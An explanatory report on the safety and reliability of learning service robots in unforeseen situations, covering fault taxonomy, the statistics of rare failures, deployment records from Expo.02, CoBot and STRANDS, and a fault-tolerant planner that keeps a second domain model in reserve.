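# Safety and reliability of learning robots in unforeseen situations among people

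## What an unforeseen situation is and why it matters for robots among people

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial automation. It may vacuum a flat, carry trays in a care home, guide visitors through a museum or clear a kitchen table. Industrial robots traditionally work in areas closed off by barriers, which makes them much easier to declare safe. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) points out that the engineer then only has to show that the barrier works. A service robot has no such barrier because it works among the people it serves. Some service robots also learn, so their behaviour keeps changing after the manufacturer has finished testing. Their safety therefore depends a good deal on what they do in situations that nobody specified in advance.

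### Fault, error, failure, hazard and risk

In an example from Ertle's (2013) engineering dissertation, *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, someone tells a robot to take the dishes to the kitchen sink. The robot puts them on the flat, empty ceramic stove top beside the sink. One cooking plate is still hot, and the dishes include a plastic salad bowl. The possible outcomes range from toxic vapour to a fatal house fire.

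Engineers divide such an accident into a fault, an error and a failure, as defined in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a defect or disturbance, such as software that treats any flat, free area near the sink as a place to put things and takes no account of heat. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault causes, such as the robot's map listing the stove top as a shelf. A failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside, such as the gripper dropping the bowl onto the hot plate. Months can pass between the fault and the failure, since the fault lies dormant through every meal when the stove is cold. An error also need not lead to a failure. If the counter is free and the robot uses that instead, the wrong entry in its map causes no harm.

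According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system fails when it departs from its specification, but also when the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. A robot can therefore fail while doing exactly what its specification required. Failures in unforeseen situations are often of this second kind, which is a problem because every part of the robot can pass inspection afterwards.

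A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, in this case plastic lying against a strong heat source. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Voos and Ertle (2009), in *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots*, call a robot safe if the risk stays below an accepted level at all times during operation, so a safe robot can still carry some risk. A robot can also be dangerous without being heavy, fast or broken. In the kitchen, the damaging energy comes from the stove, so even a robot built entirely of foam could start the fire.

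Dependability is broader than safety or reliability. It is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. It includes availability (the robot is ready when someone needs it), reliability (it keeps working correctly) and safety (it causes no catastrophe), among other properties. These properties can conflict, since a robot that never leaves its charging dock is very safe but does no useful work.

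### Four means of dependability, and robustness

Avižienis and colleagues group the ways of achieving dependability into four categories. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the design, for instance by requiring a heat entry for every surface in the robot's object library. Fault removal finds and repairs the faults that got in anyway, through testing and verification, which checks that the software meets its specification. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will show up and what the consequences will be. Fault tolerance lets the system deliver correct service while part of it is faulty.

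In *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, Lussier, Chatila and colleagues (2004) class fault prevention and removal as ways to avoid faults, and fault forecasting and tolerance as ways to live with the faults that remain, since avoidance almost never succeeds completely. To tolerate a fault, a system detects the resulting error and then recovers from it. Computers often recover by rollback, which means returning to a state saved before the error occurred. Rollback can restore a robot's software but can't repair a bowl the robot has scorched, so a robot that handles physical things has to catch its errors earlier than an office computer does.

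The same paper separates fault tolerance from robustness. Lussier and colleagues define fault tolerance as correct service despite faults in the robot's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a broken sensor or a software fault. The Santa Fe Institute once collected seventeen definitions of robustness, but here it means correct service in adverse situations caused by an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change in the light that disturbs the cameras.

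In the stove example, if the robot's heat sensor has failed, coping with the hot plate is a matter of fault tolerance. If every part works and the cook has simply left the plate on, it is a matter of robustness. But if the missing heat rule counts as a software fault, the second case is also a matter of fault tolerance. Lussier and colleagues admit that the two are not always easy to tell apart in practice, especially with sensors and motors. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Engineers mostly handle faults with redundancy, such as a second unit that takes over. To help the robot cope with its environment, they give it several different ways to sense the same thing, methods for handling uncertain measurements, and the ability to make a new plan when the old one stops working.

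### Situations on the list and off it

Lussier and colleagues also classify situations by whether the designers specified them:

- Nominal situations are those of normal work. The stove is cold and the counter is clear.
- Explicitly specified adverse situations are harmful or obstructive, and the specification covers them. A person steps into the robot's path, or the battery runs low.
- Unexpected adverse situations are harmful or obstructive too, but the specification does not mention them. For a robot whose designers thought only about collisions, the bowl on the stove belongs here.

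Whether a situation counts as unexpected depends on what the robot's specification covers. Once someone adds hot stoves to the specification, an event involving a hot stove is no longer unexpected, and the robot can have a response ready. Designers can keep adding situations for years, but only one at a time and only after someone has thought of them.

This is why measures taken at design time cover only the nominal and the specified situations. A hazard list contains only what its writers thought of. Verification checks the software against the specification, so even a flawless proof doesn't cover what the specification leaves out. Testing in a real kitchen may reveal something that was on no list, but testers mostly build their scenes from the list, and otherwise they depend on luck to find what it missed.

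Voos and Ertle distinguish passive measures, which are taken at design time, from active measures, which work while the robot is running. They conclude from earlier investigations that testing and verification are not effective for the control software of a complex autonomous robot, because safety depends on the combined state of the robot, its surroundings and the people nearby, and nobody can foresee all the combinations. They still want engineers to use passive measures, but say these are not enough.

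Eder and colleagues point out that active measures have a practical advantage, because a check during operation has to examine only what the robot is about to do, out of the huge number of things it might do. But the check compares behaviour with a safety requirement that somebody had to write beforehand. "Keep plastic away from heat" covers many more kitchens than "do not put the salad bowl on the stove", though somebody still had to foresee that kind of danger. It does not cover a power plug that has fallen into the flowerpot the robot is about to water, another of Ertle's examples.

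### What learning changes

According to Eder and colleagues, conventional safety assurance assumes that the system is available in its final form before anyone uses it and that engineers can predict the conditions it will meet. A robot that learns new tasks from its users violates both assumptions. The behaviour that matters does not yet exist when assessors evaluate the robot, and the task is defined by a user such as a cook or a nurse rather than a safety engineer.

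Even when a human demonstration is safe, the movement a robot learns from it can need its own safety assessment. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. Its hand motion was quite different from the person's, partly because it gripped the pendulum differently.

Avižienis and colleagues count every modification during a system's working life as maintenance, and maintenance as a form of development. They had repairs and software updates by outside parties in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a robot that modifies itself, which means it is back in development while operating in someone's home. Ertle likewise reasons that such a system now differs from the version its engineers designed, and concludes that learning is in the first instance not supportable from a safety point of view.

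Forbidding learning does not solve the problem, however. Ertle also observes that a robot that cannot learn tends to end up in the same hazardous situation whenever the same conditions recur. Such a robot has the advantage of staying as the engineers tested it, but it also keeps every mistake the tests missed until someone corrects it.

### The arithmetic of rare events

If a trial runs for T hours without harm, one can state with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below 3/T per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that harm occurs at a constant average rate of λ per hour and that one hour has no influence on the next. The probability of no harm in T hours is then e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3 (more exactly 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20). The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/T, a trial of this length would be free of harm less than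 one time in twenty.

After 3,000 hours without harm, the engineers can rule out only harm rates above about 1 in 1,000 hours. To show a rate below one harm per million hours, they need about 3 million hours without harm, or roughly 4.7 million if one harm occurs. For self-driving cars, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) applies the same reasoning to fatal accidents per kilometre, with a factor that ranges from 2.99 to 9.21 depending on the confidence wanted, where 9.21 corresponds to 99.99%.

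| Rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Harm-free hours needed | One robot running day and night | 10,000 robots working 5 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | less than a day |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 6 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 2 months |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 160 years |

The encouraging figures in the last column depend on 10,000 robots that are already in people's homes. Only a fleet in service can gather that much evidence in a reasonable time, so the robots are tested on customers. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic systems, recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

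The same multiplication explains why rare situations matter. If a robot meets a situation once in 100,000 hours of work, a 3,000-hour trial has a 97% chance of missing it. But a fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 5 hours a day, works 50,000 hours a day and so meets it every two days on average. If engineers know only that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000 hours, the fleet could, as far as they know, cause nearly 50 harms a day.

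Now suppose there are a thousand such situations, each equally rare. A robot meets one of them every 100 hours on average, or about every three weeks of work. The 3,000-hour trial reveals about 30 of them. The engineers fix those 30, but the other 97% are still unfixed when the robots go to customers.

Real software behaves somewhat like this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that the faults that show up often are found and repaired first, leaving faults that each show up rarely. In test data from a command and control system, the total running time after the 40th failure was 22 times the mean time to failure reached by then, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Each further gain in reliability required proportionally more testing. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each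 caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. One machine would practically never show such a fault, but in the fleet above each would show up about every two and a half years, and a hundred of them would produce an error every nine days.

People in aviation already reason about fleets this way. The usual requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini calculate a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure happens in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

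### When the robot or its surroundings change

All of this assumes that the rate is constant, that the robot doesn't change, and that it works in use as it did in the trial. The last assumption is doubtful. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure belongs to a product in a particular environment, and when they wrote, nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for another one. Three thousand hours without incident in a show apartment are therefore weak evidence of how reliable the robot will be in a flat with two toddlers and a dog.

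A software update breaks the assumption that the robot stays the same. Most updates are improvements, but a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit on how much a bad repair can increase unreliability. Strictly, the count of harm-free hours restarts from zero after each update. Learning restarts it continually. If a robot changes its behaviour every night and works 5 hours a day, each version runs for only 5 hours. Even if those hours pass without harm, the rule of three rules out only rates above 0.6 harms per hour, or three per working day. Pooling the hours of a fleet of 10,000 robots no longer helps much, because each robot has learned in a different home and behaves differently.

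Engineers usually know something about the robot before the trial begins, so ignoring all prior knowledge is too strict. Bayesian methods use this knowledge by giving the unknown rate a probability distribution, which the assessor states before the trial and updates afterwards. In practice, hardly anyone can defend a complete distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore requires only a few defensible statements from the assessor and uses the least favourable distribution that fits them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to self-driving cars. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), it can reduce the necessary testing to a feasible amount where confidence is already high, though every software version still needs some testing on the road.

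*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites methods that use safe operation before a software change as evidence of safety after it, assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption may be reasonable for an update that a team of engineers has reviewed, but when a robot has taught itself something new, whether the change is an improvement still has to be established.

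Salako and Muhammad find that coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. In their example, a monitor can override a car's planned manoeuvre. Of its 50,000 logged decisions, two were needless interventions and two were missed dangers, but a coarse log records only four failures, without separating the two kinds. A household robot that logs little more than "task aborted" has the same weakness, because its log doesn't distinguish a needless stop from a narrowly avoided burn.

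Bishop, of the Centre for Software Reliability at City University in London, argues that one may claim more safety than prior testing alone supports, because safeguards outside the software can prevent an accident and because engineers correct faults once failures come to light. Both reasons apply to robots at home, where a person may snatch the bowl off the stove and one report can lead to a correction for all 10,000 machines. But the argument holds only if somebody is in the room, which may not be the case in a care home at night. It also depends on someone recognising the failure and on the repair not making matters worse.

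### The unlikely and the unimagined

The word "unforeseen" covers two kinds of situation that need different treatment. The first kind is merely unlikely. A designer can name such a situation, estimate how often it will occur, and decide whether to prepare for it. One example is a hot plate, a plastic bowl and an errand to the sink coinciding. The estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, but someone can correct it later.

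Other situations are ones that nobody imagined, so nobody can estimate how probable they are. A risk calculation that multiplies the probability of each listed hazard by its severity and adds up the results counts these missing hazards as zero. Safety margins do not help, because doubling every figure on the list still leaves the missing ones at zero.

Counting harm-free hours has an advantage here because it takes every harm into account, whether or not anyone named it in advance. A bound calculated from those hours with the rule of three therefore covers unimagined situations too, as long as the trial resembled real use. But the bound doesn't identify those situations, so designers can't use it to prepare for them.

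People also differ in which situations they can imagine. A fire inspector or the parent of a three-year-old would probably have thought of the stove within a minute, and Ertle notes how creative small children are in causing accidents at home. Asking more people, with more varied experience, improves the list but cannot show that it is complete.

Three questions are therefore worth asking about any method claimed to provide safety in unforeseen situations: what its designers still had to foresee, how the robot or someone watching it notices the trouble, and what the robot does then. The last question is easy to neglect because most robots have a fallback, a behaviour prepared for when the normal one is no longer safe, and usually the fallback is to stop. Stopping is suitable when a robot is about to bump into somebody, but if the robot has just left a plastic bowl on a hot plate, the bowl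 will keep melting after the robot stops.

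## What went wrong in long deployments in museums, offices and care homes

In 2002, eleven robots spent five months guiding visitors through a pavilion at Expo.02, the Swiss national exhibition. When something went wrong, they usually stopped and waited for staff, which happened about 25 times a day. Their builders published the counts, as did two later projects, one with office robots at Carnegie Mellon University and one with robots in a British office and a Viennese care home. All these robots drove slowly, and none had to pick anything up, so they could not make mistakes in handling objects. But they met many situations that their designers had not planned for.

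### Eleven tour guides at Expo.02

The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne developed the tour guide RoboX, and its spin-off company BlueBotics built it. Each robot was 1.65 metres tall, weighed 115 kilograms and moved at up to 0.6 metres per second, about half walking pace. *Robox at Expo.02* (Siegwart, Arras and colleagues, 2003) reports 159 days of operation and 686,000 visitors on about 315 square metres. The robots ran for 13,313 hours and travelled some 3,300 kilometres.

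In *Designing a Secure and Robust Mobile Interacting Robot for the Long Term*, Tomatis, Terrien and colleagues counted any problem that required human intervention as a failure, except when someone pressed the emergency button, which visitors could release themselves, or when a robot got stuck too close to an object and staff simply moved it. They counted 4,086 critical failures, in which the robot stopped until somebody intervened.

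| Source of the critical failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction computer (speech, face, tour script) | 3,216 | 79% |
| Robot lost its position | 504 | 12% |
| Navigation software | 190 | 5% |
| Hardware | 176 | 4% |

The interaction software was new, and the team had only two days to test on site before the opening. A typical repair was double-clicking to restart a program. The software that controlled the robot's movement ran on a separate computer with a real-time operating system, so a crash in the tour script did not disable obstacle avoidance.

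RoboX robots got lost 504 times. Each robot estimated its position partly from the turning of its wheels, and the estimate went badly wrong if someone pushed the robot without first using the switch that disconnects the motors. According to Siegwart and colleagues, pavilion staff did this most often, when they pushed and turned robots to clear jams in the crowd. Visitors who copied the staff came second. The team discovered this only around day 50, when they saw a new colleague push a robot this way.

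Tomatis and colleagues do not count these cases as software failures, because the localisation software assumes that nobody moves the robot this way. In Lussier and colleagues' terms, these cases are failures of robustness.

### Watchdogs and the frozen scan

A watchdog is a device or program that checks for a regular signal from another program and acts when the signal doesn't arrive. On RoboX, a program called the security controller monitored four others: speed control, obstacle avoidance, and the drivers for the laser scanners and the bumpers. If one of them failed, the security controller tried to restart it. If that didn't work, it stopped the robot and e-mailed the maintenance staff.

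The security controller could fail too, so it had to send its own signal to a small separate processor. This processor stopped the motors and sounded an alarm if it received no signal for 200 milliseconds, if the robot exceeded its maximum speed, or if the main computer did not acknowledge a bumper contact.

In the fifth week, heat in the pavilion caused laser scanners to fail. The temperature had reached 35 °C in the room and up to 90 °C near the electronics. The safety software did not cover this case, so obstacle avoidance kept receiving the last scan from before the failure, and the robot drove on until it hit the next object. A watchdog can confirm that a program is running without detecting that its data are out of date. The only remaining protection was the robot's low speed and its bumpers, which stopped it on contact.

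The team added this failure to the security controller's checks only after somebody had seen a collision. Tomatis and colleagues note that some errors came to light within days and others, which even a generous trial period would have missed, only after one or two months.

### What mean time between failures measures

Mean time between failures, or MTBF, is the total running time divided by the number of failures. For Expo.02 this gives

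13,313 hours ÷ 4,086 critical failures ≈ 3.26 hours.

Jensen, Tomatis and colleagues (2005) report the same figure in *Robots Meet Humans* and call it satisfactory for a system the team built from scratch within a year. On an average day about eight robots ran for ten hours each, so the staff intervened 25 times a day.

The mean time between failures (MTBF) depends heavily on which failures one counts. Counting only the navigation computer's failures, including the lost robots, gives 13,313 hours ÷ 694 failures, or about 19 hours. Excluding the lost robots gives 13,313 ÷ 190, or about 70 hours. All three figures describe the same machines over the same five months, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise 70 hours for a robot that needs attention every three hours.

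The mean time between failures (MTBF) also depends on the period chosen. Tomatis and colleagues give 1.41 hours for the first three weeks and 4.61 hours for the rest, while Siegwart and colleagues give 8.6 hours excluding the first four weeks. Jensen and colleagues report that the MTBF rose from 1 to 7 hours in the first 30 days but fell again in the last month, after the exhibition extended its opening time from 10 to 12 hours a day. The batteries wore out faster, and the overstretched staff did not always stop visitors from kicking or pushing the robots.

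MTBF is an even poorer measure of harm. Jensen and colleagues report no accidents and no complaints about safety, although the robots failed critically more than 4,000 times. Most of these failures left a robot standing silently in a crowd, which is annoying but hardly dangerous. By contrast, *Expect the Unexpected* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2021) mentions a security robot that ran over a child in a shopping mall in 2016 and kept going. Nobody had to restart it, so a log of interventions like Expo.02's might not have recorded a failure.

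The accident-free hours are better evidence of safety than the mean time between failures (MTBF), but still weak. By the rule of three, 13,313 hours without an accident rule out only rates above about one accident per 4,400 hours. Those hours also came from a slow robot with foam bumpers, in a hall with staff on duty.

### CoBot: asking for help in the corridor

Carnegie Mellon's CoBots escorted visitors and carried objects through office buildings, largely without supervision. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that four of them covered 1,006 kilometres between May 2011 and November 2014. This took 1,279.5 hours over 3,199 deployments, most of them short.

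In 3,003 deployments, or 94%, no operator had to correct the robot's estimate of its position. The other 196 needed 222 corrections in total, one for every 5.8 hours of running time. Biswas and Veloso were testing localisation, so they did not count any other kind of help. More than 80% of the corrections came within the first half kilometre, largely because the operator had entered an inaccurate starting position. As at Expo.02, people caused many of the failures that seemed to be the robot's.

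Some of the remaining problems occurred on floors where chairs and tables hid the walls that the robots used to find their way. In February 2014 the team introduced a method that also used these unmapped objects as temporary reference points, and the mean distance between corrections rose from 4.8 to 8.1 kilometres.

The CoBots have no arms, so they need people's help to get through a building, for example at a lift. If nobody responds, the robot e-mails the research group with its estimated location, its task and the reason it is stuck. A developer can then inspect the robot and send it commands over the web. One robot sent such an e-mail after waiting at the lifts for more than five minutes.

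The e-mails also helped with unplanned events. Once a robot reported that it could not get past an office because an occupant, annoyed by its noise, had blocked the corridor with cardboard boxes. No diagnostic program would have found this problem, since the robot was working perfectly. The team has since made the robots drive more slowly past that office to reduce their noise.

Stopping when blocked also helped the CoBots. Their planner is based on the assumption that only people will block a corridor, so the robot stops and asks them to let it pass instead of searching for a way around. This slows the robot in a crowd, but keeps it from steering towards a gap that is really a glass wall. Bright sunlight sometimes makes the sensors detect obstacles that aren't there, and the robot stops for those too.

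### STRANDS: four weeks without an expert

The STRANDS project developed robots to run for weeks and learn from the experience. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports two deployments in a security company's office in Tewkesbury, England, and two in a large care home in Vienna. In the office the robot checked fire doors and looked for unusual activity. In the care home it guided visitors, gave out information and accompanied walking therapy. The four deployments lasted 104 days in total, and the robots travelled 116 kilometres.

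A run ended when the robot failed and could not recover, or when it needed help from an expert that it had not asked for. In 2014 the team aimed for 15 days and managed seven, mostly because its own software crashed or locked up. In 2015 the longest run lasted 28 days, until the motors stopped responding to commands. Of that year's seven runs, one ended because a decorator switched the robot off, two because of bugs in the project's software, and four because of other hardware or software faults, such as problems with USB drivers, power cables and the network.

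| | Expo.02 | CoBot | STRANDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 11 | 4 | one in each of 4 deployments |
| Running time | 13,313 hours | 1,279.5 hours | about 2,500 hours |
| Distance | 3,316 km | 1,006 km | 116 km |
| Interruption counted | robot stops until someone intervenes | operator corrects the robot's position | a continuous run ends |
| Average time between interruptions | 3.3 hours | 5.8 hours | 58 hours |

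The entries in the last row are not comparable, as the row above shows. The STRANDS run times included overnight charging, and in 2015 the robot spent only about half of its permitted working time on tasks. More importantly, a run did not end if the robot or the people around it could solve the problem.

During the two 2015 deployments, which totalled 62 days, the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation failures, or about 37 a day. Hawes and colleagues count an attempt as successful if no further failure follows within a minute or a metre of travel, and 900 attempts met that standard. When a robot found no valid path, it first waited and tried again. It could then back up along the route it had taken, with a camera pointing backwards, and finally ask for help on its screen and aloud. These measures worked in 707 of 1,700 attempts. When a robot got stuck on carpet, it sent stronger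 commands to its motors, which worked in only 16 of 263 attempts.

The team dealt with software faults in much the same way. The system automatically restarted programs that crashed or began to send data too slowly. It ran most components only when needed, which gave them fewer opportunities to fail. Each time the robot docked to charge, it reset its estimated position to the known location of the dock, so errors could not build up over weeks.

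STRANDS is also an early test of a robot that changes while in service. The robot logged how long each stretch of its route took and whether it got through, and it learned from these logs to avoid stretches that often caused trouble at a given time of day. It could choose only among routes that an engineer had drawn to avoid off-limits zones. A wrong lesson could therefore make it take a longer route but not enter a forbidden area. This restriction makes its learning much easier to accept than that of a robot that teaches itself new movements, but it also limits what the robot can learn.

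### Rescue robots, tanks and kitchens

Outdoor robots fail for different reasons from indoor ones. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles, mostly from field tests for urban search and rescue or military use. One study covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center. According to the summary in *Fault Tolerance in Control Architectures for Mobile Robots* (Crestani and Godary-Dejean, 2012), the 24 robots ranged from a 3.6-kilogram crawler to a tank of more than 27 tonnes, and their overall mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours.

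Two makes of robot had nearly the same mean time between failures (MTBF), about 6 hours, but one was available 90% of the time and the other only 36%. Availability is usually MTBF divided by the sum of MTBF and the mean time to repair. By that formula, the first make took about 40 minutes to repair on average and the second nearly 11 hours. For somebody who relies on a robot to get out of bed, the difference in repair time matters more than the MTBF.

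Effectors (the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings) and control systems failed most often. Dirt got into gears, and tracks came off their wheels. In one of the ten studies, which followed 13 robots for two years, the platform accounted for 42% of the field robots' failures and the control system for 29%. At Expo.02, by comparison, hardware caused only 4% of critical failures, so a reliability figure from rubble is of little use in a museum, as Littlewood and Strigini would expect. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, also reports that among human errors, slips (doing the right thing badly) were more common than mistakes (deciding on the wrong thing).

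In *Unexpected Situations in Service Robot Environment*, Küstenmacher, Akhtar and colleagues examine failures of a household robot, Care-O-bot 3, during demonstrations and competitions in an apartment-like setting. They concentrate on cases in which every internal component works but the task still fails, and sort these into disturbances, imperfect perception, inadequate planning and problems with chaining actions into a sequence. A maintenance log that lists broken parts would contain none of these failures, so it may be of little use for a robot working in a kitchen.

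### Who comes when the robot is stuck

All of these teams depended on people nearby. Honig and Oron-Gilad argue that designers should plan for this from the start, because no design will eliminate unexpected failures. They draw on the Theory of Graceful Extensibility, which the safety researcher David Woods developed to explain how complex systems cope with surprise. In this theory, each unit, whether a person, a machine or an organisation, can adapt only within a limited range. When a surprise pushes one unit towards its limit, the others have to share some of their capacity with it, and they can do so only if the necessary connections already exist.

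Their example is Maggie, who is 85 and at the mall with a robot that carries her shopping. A sensor fails, and the robot no longer recognises people or obstacles. Maggie could lead it by the hand while it displays a warning. A security guard could put her bags in a trolley and lock the robot away, or her daughter could collect Maggie and the robot. The robot has to be designed with each solution in mind. The daughter can take it only if it is light enough to lift into her car, and the guard can help only if it is easy to move and somebody has arranged a place to keep it.

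The deployments partly support this view. When something pressed the STRANDS robot's bumper, a hardware cut-off stopped it from driving, and it could only ask someone to push it free. In 2015 this worked in 177 of 325 attempts. That is a respectable result given that the helpers were office workers, care staff and passers-by, and each rescue may have saved a run. But almost half of the attempts failed, even though the robot repeated its requests.

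A robot cannot always rely on a bystander, who may be absent, frail or untrained. Some residents of the Viennese care home had severe dementia, and the robot could ask for a push only because staff were nearby. An 85-year-old living alone cannot move a machine that weighs as much as RoboX. Honig and Oron-Gilad acknowledge part of this problem. They write that if the robot has started a fire, people who would normally help may refuse or be unavailable, and worried customers may overwhelm the call centre when Maggie needs to get through.

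People who try to help a robot can also cause problems. Staff at Expo.02 pushed robots out of the crowd, and this became the main reason that robots got lost. The staff did not always use the switch they had for this purpose, and a stranger in a shop would not even know that there was one.

Help from bystanders is also hard to scale. If a home robot worked five hours a day and failed as often as RoboX, someone would have to help it three times every two days. A fleet of 10,000 would need about 15,000 interventions a day. If each robot failed only once every 70 working hours, the fleet would still need about 700 a day, and customers would have to handle most of them.

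Bystanders help most when the robot has stopped somewhere harmless and only needs a push or a restart. They are much less dependable as a defence against danger, because a robot that fails to detect a hazard, such as plastic it has put on a hot plate, will not request help.

### Few figures for learned robots

The robots now entering homes, hospitals and shops increasingly rely on learned policies, which turn camera images directly into movements. There is little public data on whether these robots need help more or less often than RoboX did. Honig and Oron-Gilad complained in 2021 that information about robot failures was hard to obtain, and suggested that companies put appearing perfect ahead of communicating openly.

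*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), by the robot maker Astribot, shows how the emphasis has shifted toward what robots can do. The company's S1 robots do chores such as packing a backpack and lifting out a garbage bag, and an AI assistant remembers the user's preferences. The abstract presents these as representative use cases and doesn't report running hours, failures or interventions. The safety measures it describes would be familiar to the older teams: the software checks that the robot is ready before it acts, allows only one movement task at a time and lets the user cancel it.

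The record is incomplete even for museum robots, the best-documented group. Horizon, a British research institute, is joining a project on the failure modes of Lindsey, a robot tour guide that has worked in a museum in Lincoln since 2018. Horizon's announcement of the project does not include a failure rate.

An intervention rate for learned robots would need a careful definition, since a remote operator can take over a home robot without anyone in the room noticing. But some companies should already have the data. Astribot says that expert demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a failed grasp or a stalled movement. It therefore lets the trained robot work by itself, has people step in when necessary, and trains the next version on the recordings. A company that works this way has to record its interventions, so it could also count them and publish the number alongside the hours of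 operation.

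## A robot planner with a second model in reserve

When software failed on the Expo.02 tour guides or the STRANDS robots, the usual remedy was to restart it. A restart helps if a program has crashed or locked up, but it doesn't correct a programming mistake. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a public laboratory in Toulouse, tried another remedy for a robot's planner, the part that decides what to do next. They gave the robot two descriptions of its world, written in different ways, and a small program that switches to the second when the first leads to trouble. Lussier, Gallien and colleagues (2007) presented the system, and *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) explains its algorithm and reports the tests.

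### What a planner does

A planner is software that finds actions that lead from the present situation to a goal. Its domain model lists the objects in the robot's world, the actions the robot can take and the constraints on them, for instance that the camera must be ready before the robot takes a photo. Its planning engine searches for a plan that satisfies all the constraints. The Toulouse team used the IxTeT engine, which sets variables, such as an action's start time, one by one and keeps checking that every constraint still holds.

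Plans often fail because the robot didn't know everything when it made them. The robot can make a new plan from where it is, or keep the usable parts of the old plan and repair the rest. Both methods work well when a path is blocked, but they help much less when the domain model is wrong, because the new plan comes from the same model. For example, if the model allows too little time for crossing a room, every new plan that includes the crossing will also run late.

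Tests easily miss such mistakes, because a wrong constraint can have no effect until the robot pursues a particular goal in a particular situation. *Fault tolerant planning*, a later summary of the work, concludes that even formal verification and intensive testing cannot guarantee that every such fault is removed. The team therefore aimed to make the planner tolerate the faults that remain.

### Four detectors and a switch

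One might expect the robot to make a plan with each model and become suspicious if they differ. This doesn't work because two good plans can have almost nothing in common. A rover can photograph five rocks clockwise or anticlockwise, and neither order is wrong. The team therefore needed ways to recognise a bad plan without comparing it to another, and Powell and colleagues describe four:

- A watchdog timer limits how long the planner may search. It catches a search that is too slow or has got stuck.
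- A plan analyser checks a finished plan against a set of required properties before the robot acts on it.
- A plan failure detector notices during execution that an action has failed.
- An online goal checker verifies, as the robot carries out the plan, whether it has actually reached its goals.

A coordinating program called FTplan uses these detectors to choose between the planners. It sends a request to one planner and starts the timer. If the time runs out or the analyser rejects the plan, FTplan records that planner as failed and sends the request to the other one. If the plan passes, FTplan clears the record and the robot carries out the plan. FTplan then updates the list of goals that are still attainable. If an action failed, it sends the next request to the other planner, which plans from the robot's new situation.

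FTplan stops only when every planner has failed in a row from the same situation. It then reports the mission failure to the operator so that the system can go into a safe state. It never excludes a planner permanently, because a correct plan can fail when the robot meets an obstacle, and a faulty model can still produce good plans when the fault doesn't affect them.

The planners can work in turn, as just described, or in parallel. If both search at once, a second plan may be ready when the first one fails. This saves time in an emergency but takes twice the computing power even when nothing goes wrong. The team built and tested the version in which the planners work in turn.

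The arrangement depends on FTplan itself being correct. Powell and colleagues want it to be simple enough that engineers can show that it has no faults, or at least reasonably assume it has none.

### A rover with 28 faults

The team tested the system on a planetary rover with real robot software and simulated hardware. The rover had to photograph rocks, send data to an orbiter while it was overhead, and return to its starting point, steering around obstacles that were not on its map. The hardest mission used a square 12 metres across, with five rocks to photograph, four time windows for sending data and five long, thin obstacles.

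The first model had already guided a real robot indoors and outdoors. It gives the rover's position in coordinates, so it can plan a drive between any two points. The team wrote the second model specially and made it deliberately different. It refers to places by name, such as the start or a particular rock, so it needs an extra action for a rover that has stopped somewhere without a name, typically after a failed drive.

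The team imitated programming mistakes through mutation, making small deliberate changes to a program, such as altering a number or swapping two variables. A tool called Sesame supplied 28 such faults. One simulated rover had only the first model, with a fault in it, while the other had the same faulty model and the intact second one, with FTplan managing both.

The team tested each fault with every combination of four missions and four sets of obstacles. Small differences in timing can change how a run ends, so the team ran each of the 16 combinations three times, for a total of 48 runs per fault. Each run took about 20 minutes, so testing one fault took one rover about 16 hours. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that three repetitions are too few for statistical conclusions about any one combination.

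The rover with the reserve model missed fewer goals of every kind. The team also counted how many missions failed, meaning the rover missed at least one goal. By this stricter measure, the reserve model reduced failed missions by 41% in the three easier worlds and by 29% across all four. In the fourth world, even a planner without injected faults often found no way past the long obstacles.

When its first model had a fault, the rover with two models still did worse than a rover with a single fault-free model. Powell and colleagues attribute this to late detection. The prototype had no plan analyser, because designing one is a research project of its own, so it detected most bad plans only when they failed. By then the rover might already have missed the orbiter, and switching models could not undo that.

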